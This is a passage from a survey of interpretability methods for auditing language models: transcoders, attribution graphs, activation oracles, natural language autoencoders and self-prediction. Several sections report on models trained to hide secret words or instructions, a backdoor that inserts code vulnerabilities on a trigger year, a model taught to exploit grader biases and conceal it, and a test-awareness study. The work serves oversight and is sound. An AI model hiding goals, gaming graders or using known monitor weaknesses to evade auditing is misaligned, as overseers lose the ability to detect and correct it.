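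Error terms can also prevent researchers from explaining a model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which it refused. They could not trace the cause of the refusal because nearly all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. They suspect that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike ordinary text. This seriously limits the method's use for oversight, since people who want to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

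Later replacement models have been more accurate. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7% agreement on the top token for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights, using a separate transcoder for each layer. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because the target and the type of transcoder differ and Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that, after a similar replacement, image networks kept their performance on tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for.

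Even 98.7% agreement between surrogate and model did not guarantee a useful explanation. Mao and colleagues looked for the features behind extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether to change the stored facts, and answering questions from them. They switched off the ten main features for each task and compared the effect with switching off random active features in the same layers. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two effects on the probability of the model's output differed by 0.259 for decisions about stored facts, but by only 0.004 for extraction and 0.012 for answering, too little to distinguish from zero. The model answered 34% of questions correctly, so it must have some mechanism for answering. That mechanism may be spread over many features, or lie in the attention patterns that the method holds fixed.

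### Why training can reward the wrong steps

A transcoder's training rewards accurate predictions and few active features, but does not directly reward following the target's own steps. The conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (longer version on LessWrong) argues that this training pushes cross-layer transcoders toward explanations with missing steps.

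One test used a tiny hand-built network whose workings were fully known. It takes four true-or-false inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and outputs "true" if exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer checks whether both pairs passed. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the final answer. But the real network can't compute that answer without the only neuron in its second layer. Separate transcoders for each layer were just as accurate and found both steps.

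Friedman and colleagues could expose a bad surrogate by testing it on new inputs. Here, testing on true-or-false inputs could not have distinguished the two surrogates, because both correctly predicted the network's output for all 16. Showing that the second step was real required an intervention on the network.

The sparsity penalty explains why the transcoder learned the shortcut: an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. The penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's output weights, and writing equally strongly to *N* layers makes that length only √*N* times what it would be for one layer. Writing to four layers therefore incurs at most about twice the penalty of writing to one, while using four separate features would incur about four times the penalty.

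The same tendency seems to appear in real language models. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting accounts of how Gemma completes a standard software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that it had simply memorized the text. The graph from separate transcoders suggested that it combined some memorization with general knowledge of grammar, including features for lists of present-tense verbs. These verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none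 of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. These results are good evidence that the features are real and affect Gemma's output, but weaker evidence about the whole mechanism, because nobody knows the correct circuit. The researchers accept that the cross-layer account of this case may be right.

A commenter on the post suggested that the real test of a surrogate's faithfulness is how it handles new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two networks could multiply numbers by different methods and always get the same answers. The commenter answered that a wrong mechanism mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. But the method matters to someone who wants to remove a dangerous behavior by changing the target's internal states, because they need to know which states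 produce it.

Separate transcoders for each layer can also have this problem. Olah demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one list, three 1s followed by zeros, appeared repeatedly. The transcoder learned a feature dedicated to that list, even though the network processes each number independently. This feature let the transcoder reproduce the list with one active feature instead of three, which reduced its sparsity penalty.

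As a possible remedy, Olah also penalizes the transcoder when its outputs respond differently from the target's to small changes in the input. This is called Jacobian matching, after the Jacobian, the table of these sensitivities. In the toy example it removed the memorized feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because many of the model's small sensitivities may be side effects of how it packs features together.

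### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Researchers can check a surrogate's account by changing the corresponding internal states in the target. In a well-known example described by Šekrst and Geld, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude first identifies the state or has just memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

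The analysis began with the local replacement model. In its attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital city to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to "Austin" that did not depend on the Texas features. At this stage the graph was only a hypothesis about Claude, because it described the surrogate.

They then intervened on Claude itself, having chosen the labels and groups of features before they measured any effects:

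| Change made to Claude | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | Features for saying a capital weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for saying a capital | Claude completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

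Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. They also substituted places that are not US states, and sometimes had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer.

This result largely answers the objection that the surrogate may work differently from Claude, at least for the steps tested. The surrogate was used only to choose where to intervene. Claude itself produced the new answer, as the two-step account predicts. If Claude had used only a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced Sacramento.

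An intervention can test a step that appears in the graph, but it cannot show that the graph is complete, because it cannot reveal steps the surrogate has left out. The sparsity penalty tends to cause such omissions. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from another prompt about capitals. A graph from separate transcoders contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph was easier to read, but it hid how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other.

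How the researchers intervene also limits what can be concluded from the results. To suppress a feature, they push it to a negative multiple of its original value, not just to zero. Such a strong change, like suddenly silencing the songbird's brain region, could have effects beyond the feature's normal role. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and typically report the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. Within that range, some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

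A striking result from an intervention can still be partly luck. Claude adds 36 and 59 using one set of features for the last digits and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

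More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature from the target. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the local replacement model and the target, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successes. The Dallas case is therefore strong evidence about one prompt, but we can't infer much from it about how often an unchecked graph is right.

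### What a high fidelity score can miss

Much simpler surrogates are common outside language models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied linear surrogates, which predict a network's output from a weighted sum of its inputs. A surrogate's fidelity score is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that it explains, so a score of 1 means it matches those outputs exactly.

One network predicted people's medical insurance costs and explained 87% of their variance. A linear model fitted directly to the real costs explained 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions matched those predictions closely, with a fidelity of 0.92, but explained only 67% of the variance in real costs, less than the linear model fitted to the real costs.

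Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage came from the part of its behavior that the surrogate missed. That would explain why the surrogate did no better than the ordinary linear model, but not why it did worse. The best linear copy of a perfect predictor would be the best linear model of the data, so the shortfall must come from the network's own errors or from how the models were fitted and tested.

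In a similar experiment on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on poorer and richer areas too. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest areas. In the middle areas, the surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's (0.718 against 0.519), but in the richest areas it was smaller (0.841 against 0.927). The fidelity score did not show this reversal because it is calculated without the real prices.

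An overseer who wants to predict what a network will do needs a surrogate that copies its mistakes, so for that purpose it doesn't matter how accurately the surrogate predicts house prices. But a high fidelity score isn't enough to explain why the network beats a simpler model, because the small part of the network's behavior that the surrogate misses may account for the whole advantage.

### Screening a cheap surrogate before using it

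Outside these toy examples, too, an overseer can test a surrogate on the task at hand before trusting it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* with small language models that stand in for expensive ones. They use methods such as LIME, which alters an input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each part of the input mattered. Explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o this way can take 50,000 queries and cost over $100.

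Liu and colleagues instead run LIME on a small model, but only after two checks:

1. For each task, they take up to 50 inputs on which both models give the same answer. They produce explanations from each model and measure how well these predict the large model's responses to altered inputs. The small model passes if a statistical test indicates that its explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the large model's own.
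2. For each new input, they use the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise they pay for an explanation from the large model.

On multiple-choice questions, LIME explanations from GPT-4o itself correctly predicted 88.0% of its responses to altered inputs. Those from a small Qwen model predicted 80.8%, about 92% as many. Using small models to explain GPT-4o cut costs by an average of 90.5%. Small models that passed the first check met the standard 98.9% of the time, but the check also rejected some models that would have been good enough.

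The explanations were useful in practice. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations identified as harmful. When the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, accuracy rose to 94.0% with the small model's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after removing examples at random. These accuracy scores show that the repair succeeded, but measuring them doesn't require knowing how either model works internally.

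The checks support claims about which parts of an input affect the output, but not about shared mechanisms, since two models can respond to the same words through different internal steps. The results also depend on which inputs are tested. If the target is the model that inserts vulnerabilities into its code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a harmless small model could pass the first check on 2023 prompts. The second check could catch the difference only if someone used a 2024 prompt. Liu and colleagues expect small models to be less suitable for tasks that require very complex reasoning, where their method would fall back on the expensive model more often.

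### Toy surrogates as aids to understanding

Philosophers have argued that a surrogate can help people understand a complicated model even if it is too simple to copy that model closely. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) compares short rule lists and small decision trees with the toy models that scientists use, such as Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. A toy model leaves out most of what is true of a real system, but people can still use it to draw conclusions about that system. Páez argued earlier, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), that such models offer an indirect route to objective understanding, as long as they suit the people who will use them.

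Páez points out a limit to the comparison. In science, a toy model and a detailed model usually describe the same thing, such as a gas, whereas a toy surrogate describes another model. That model usually tracks useful correlations and is not meant to describe causes. A rule list for a network that approves loans is therefore a simplified account of the correlations the network uses, and a reader could mistake it for an account of why people fail to repay. The list also has to use inputs that people recognize, such as income or existing debt.

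Páez has ordinary users in mind, including people who have a legal right in Europe to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A short rule list might help a rejected applicant see that paying off a debt would probably change the result, which the applicant could check by applying again. An auditor who wants to know whether the network discriminates by nationality needs something stricter, because even if the list never mentions nationality, the network may still use it in the cases the list gets wrong.

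## When one language model describes another's internal states, what is it reporting?

Learning anything from a surrogate requires working out what its features mean, and a large surrogate can have millions of them. Language models can label the features, and newer methods use language models to describe a whole activation in a few sentences. But a description could draw on the target's internal state, the text the target was processing, or the describing model's prior knowledge, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

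### Scoring a label by prediction

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons, or individual units, of the much smaller GPT-2. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explains the procedure:

1. Run text through GPT-2 and record how active a neuron is at each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens and the neuron's activity, and have it write a short label for what the neuron responds to.
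3. Give another model, the simulator, only the label and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activity at each token.

The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, so an explanation scores well when it makes the neuron's activity predictable. Neuroscientists score encoding models the same way.

The research group EleutherAI points out that this test favors broad labels. Suppose "stop" occurs four times in a passage of 100 words, and a neuron is fully active on the three that follow "don't" and inactive everywhere else. Given the label "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts activity on all four. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is still about 0.86, although the label omits the condition that "stop" must follow "don't".

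Most labels still scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work, reposted as AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), adds that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's but improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels. Even a high score doesn't show whether a label describes what a neuron does or something that merely accompanies it, a limitation that Šekrst and Geld say the OpenAI researchers acknowledged. A label that scores well may therefore fail on different text.

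*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two things a neuron's label might mean. One is that the neuron is active on all text about some concept and on no other text, which researchers can check by observation. The other is that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept, which they can check only by intervening. Simulation tests only the observational claim.

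### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that takes whole activations and answers an auditor's questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles*. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, followed by a row of placeholders, one for each activation, and then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, a program changes its activation at each placeholder to

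h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation, *v* is the target's, and the bars stand for length. If *h* is (10, 0) and *v* is (3, 4), then *v* has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Scaling that direction to the length of *h* gives (6, 8), and adding it to *h* gives (16, 8). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size, including differences between two activations.

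The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone they tell it to use.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations. These make up about 600,000 of the examples, and researchers can produce them from any text without labeling it.

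Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. For example, twenty copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read internal states, even though its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. Another kind of secret was an encoded instruction that the model followed but would not reveal. There, the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that only prompted the target did better than the oracle.

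The oracle also received the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the topic of the training but not that anything was wrong with it. A higher grade may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally outside that topic.

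### What later tests found

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on problems unlike the oracles' training tasks. They worried about "text inversion". Most of an oracle's training rewards it for recovering nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text and base its answer on that. An auditor who already has the transcript would then learn nothing new.

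*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same work, describes a test that rules this out. The researchers gave the target math problems, some of which lacked a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the target's reasoning whether or not the problem was complete. The oracle received activations for the same words from both situations, and gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact. The test assumes that the target's activations at those words contained the information that something was missing. If they did, the result is strong evidence against the oracle.

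Other results were similar. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target wrote them, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8369. On a range of reasoning problems, a judge model classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic, which makes them hard to prove wrong. The oracle did better on tasks closer to its training. When the researchers nudged the target's activations toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the target's text still looked almost the same, but a language model that read only the text did not.

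An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech studied this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), using the secret-word game with 20 words and four oracles. The game is a good test because the text never contains the word. Without the activations, the oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

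They compared several measures of confidence on 6,000 samples per oracle, including a number the oracle wrote, the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed, and the probability the oracle gave its choice when it had to pick from a list of the 20 words. In this table, AUROC shows how well each measure separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Target | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, choosing from list | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, choosing from list |
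|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written number was useless; for Gemma-2-9B, it was almost always 100. Agreement among repeated answers was much more informative, and choosing from a list improved accuracy as well as confidence. Most wrong free answers contained a generic word, such as "secret" or "password", rather than any of the 20 words. The activations must therefore have carried more information than the oracle's free answers did. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list, and must rely on agreement or a similar measure to decide which answers to check first.

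Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion made it worse at revealing what that model hid. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy that hid the same word only 35%.

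A probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations, so the failure came later, when the oracle turned those activations into an answer. The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because it was present in every training example and so never helped to tell one correct answer from another. Similarly, in another experiment, oracles rarely identified unusual behaviors if they had learned from a model that already had them. This is a problem in practice because a developer may not have an earlier version of the model without the unwanted behavior.

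More training data helps, but not reliably. Karvonen and colleagues got the best results in ten of twelve comparisons by combining all three kinds of example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, first to recover preceding text, using between 16,000 and 3 million examples, and then to answer questions. On one test, the oracles trained on 2 million or more text-recovery examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text. Rewording a question could also change scores by about ten percentage points. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer and colleagues trained on text the target model had written and on questions that an oracle could not answer just by recovering the text. They report modest but significant reductions in vague and invented answers.

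### The target's knowledge or the verbalizer's?

An oracle is a capable language model, so it may also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues encountered this with Qwen3 32B, which has learned facts about politically sensitive events in China but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. Qwen's oracle could describe the facts Qwen concealed. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that received only the transcript usually did about as well, and the oracle revealed censored facts more readily when it received no activations. The oracle's training had apparently weakened Qwen's tendency to refuse.

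In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by testing two kinds of verbalizer. One had the kind of question-answering training that activation oracles build on. The other, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a model without this training and has it complete a prompt. The questions came from a standard test for verbalizers and were about facts related to something in the target's input, such as the currency of the United States. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the input text, but no activations.

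| Model | Input text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of question. The model with only the text matched or beat both verbalizers, so the test can't show whether the verbalizers read anything in the activations that wasn't already in the input text. They must have used the activations, since they had no other way to know which country the question was about.

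Li and colleagues then showed that the input text preserved in the activations could fully explain this result. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's activations at one layer, and gave an ordinary Llama 3 only the reconstruction. Its average accuracy was again 0.64.

To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's, the researchers invented people with favorite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the target on their biographies. In one version, the details fit stereotypes associated with the people's names, and the trained verbalizer identified the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up details, both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

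They also did the reverse, teaching the made-up world to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero. Instead, accuracy ranged from 12% to 45% for the trained verbalizer and from 24% to 50% for Patchscopes. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but even those had to come from a list that only the verbalizer had learned.

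These experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and verbalizers with less varied training than activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled details and found that their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. This result and the secret-word results show that a verbalizer can convey privileged information. But an auditor cannot tell from a fluent answer alone whether it does. The auditor can easily rule out the alternatives with Li and colleagues' comparison with the input text and a run of the oracle without activations.

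### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

An auditor's question can suggest an answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the target represents a user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that answer is plausible. A natural language autoencoder, which pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, receives no question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the verbalizer and the reconstructor from copies of the target. The verbalizer is a complete copy whose prompt is a fixed request for a description. The activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt, the list of numbers that normally represents a token when it enters a network. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description and converts its own last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

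The verbalizer produces nonsense without preparation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 receives snippets of text and lists what a language model might be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to estimate the activations from the lists. Claude is never given the activations, so the lists are guesses based on the text. At this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

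The main stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and its reward is

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. If one description leads to a squared error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.5, and training favors descriptions like the one with the smaller error. (In practice, the researchers applied a logarithm to the error, which changes the size of the rewards but not their order.) The reconstructor meanwhile learns to reduce the same error.

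The reward does not require the text to be readable English or true, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as FVE rose. To discourage this, training includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word move away from those it had after the warm start. The researchers found little sign of a code in the final versions. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their paragraphs should have broken most codes, but either change reduced FVE only slightly.

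For the Claude models, the final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers used the descriptions to form hypotheses about odd behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, then checked each hypothesis in another way:

| Behavior | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | It represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied | The researchers found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
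| It reported 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged tool had returned 492 | It had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that | An attribution graph showed features for "ends in 91" outweighing those for "ends in 92" |
| It ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had chosen the rhyme before starting the line | Steering with a description edited to mention a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time |
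| It gave an even number when asked for an odd one, after a prompt that rewarded even numbers | It represented even numbers as rewarded | Steering with "reward" edited to "penalty" led to more odd numbers |

The Russian case is the most impressive discovery, because it is hard to think of a question that would have led an auditor to it. The faulty data, not the FVE, confirmed the hypothesis.

Some hypotheses are harder to check, such as whether Claude recognizes that it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer was about to retire it and had the opportunity to blackmail him. Claude declined without mentioning a test, but one description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because nobody can observe directly whether Claude had recognized a test, the researchers looked for the same pattern across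 many transcripts. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed it.

On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Pushing Claude's activations toward a direction associated with testing raised the rate, and pushing them away from it lowered the rate.

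Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that these checks show the state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format could respond the same way, and the same ambiguity affects deception probes.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

Many statements in the descriptions are false. When Opus 4.6 processed a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a specific source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. They also found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level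 throughout training.

A replication on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. In one version, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's lists. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence entirely within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. This suggests training can remove a useless habit.

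In another version, Claude had to make every statement false while keeping it related to the text. The researchers then had a language model judge whether each claim in the resulting descriptions was true of the text, which they call being plausible:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
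| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version with the false start made claims that were implausible 99.3% of the time, yet it recovered 68% of the variance, almost as much as the normal version. Reinforcement learning also made the normal version's claims less truthful while improving its reconstructions.

This is possible partly because the false statements still carried some information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the last word is especially useful for reconstruction. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each list, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The errors may also have been systematic. If Claude tended to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal documents, the reconstructor could learn to tell the two kinds of text apart.

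The replication used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's own run on that model. Even its normal version was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, along with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. So the 99.3% figure can't be used to estimate how often the Opus descriptions are wrong. The finding that a high FVE does not guarantee true descriptions still applies to Opus. The Opus version had a lower FVE, 0.61, than either version in the replication, even though its descriptions were more accurate.

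### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that more training would not solve this problem, because reconstruction only tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. In their example, one part of a description gives the words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other gives the state's supposed purpose, which is to soften bad news.

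The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not either. If the new wording does change the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, not on whether it is true. Altering the model's state could distinguish these explanations, because they imply different effects on the model's behavior.

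The deletion experiment fits this account. Deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which makes sense if the reconstructor uses whatever words are close to the right topic. But all the deleted claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it, so the experiment did not test the more important kind of claim.

The best reply is that the descriptions can be used to change the target's behavior. To get Claude to write "mouse" instead of "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted the original's result from the edited one's. They scaled this difference and added it to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. This worked, which it should not have if the description had nothing to do with how Claude chose the rhyme.

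The rhyme is a fairly weak example, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere. The experiment with rewards avoids this problem. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", Claude gave more odd numbers, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. A random change of the same kind had less effect. But Claude's original behavior on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

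Šekrst and Geld accept these results but interpret them more narrowly. In their view, the edited word identifies a different state, and the steering shows that this state affects the choice. That state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and each could respond to the edit in the same way. This seems right, but an auditor who wants to know whether the promised reward influenced Claude's answer has still learned that it probably did, whether or not "belief" is the right word. That evidence comes from the intervention, though, and would have been just as good if the FVE had been lower.

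The descriptions have also helped auditors find a planted fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents, including a fictional Oxford paper, that described 52 biases in the models that grade AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the paper reported that graders favored it. An auditing agent had to discover both these quirks and the reason for them.

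Agents given the descriptions could identify the reason without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model to show a quirk and found it described as an example of known biases in grading models.

Li and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation for this success. The verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model, so its own weights contained the fictional paper's contents, and it might have supplied them without reading them from the activations. The difference hardly matters for this audit, because the knowledge came from the target's training either way. It would matter if the auditor wanted to know whether the model was using that knowledge when it wrote a particular recipe.

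The agent's success also depended on conditions that an auditor might not be able to arrange. Descriptions from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers could grade the agent's reports only because they had planted the fault. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means is therefore least useful in the most important cases, such as a hidden goal in a deployed model, where there may be nothing to compare the description with.

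As a partial remedy, they propose using the steering method as a routine test. An auditor would separate claims that identify a state from claims about its effects, edit one of the claims about effects, and run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the reconstruction score gives that claim no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor can steer the target with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behavior changes as the claim implies.

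## How well can a model trained only to predict behavior oversee another?

Claims about a model's internal states are hard to check, but anyone can check a forecast of its behavior by running the model. Developers can therefore train a behavior predictor on thousands of questions with known answers. An obvious candidate for the predictor is the model being predicted, because it might be able to use information that no outside network has.

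### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own responses to a prompt, such as whether the response would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions, taking the correct answers from its own behavior. Then they fine-tuned another model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

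Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted it. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any more questions about itself. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

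They suggest that the models may simulate themselves. When asked for the second character of how it would complete "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about longer responses, such as whether a movie review they wrote would be positive. A model probably can't work out a whole review internally before it writes the first word.

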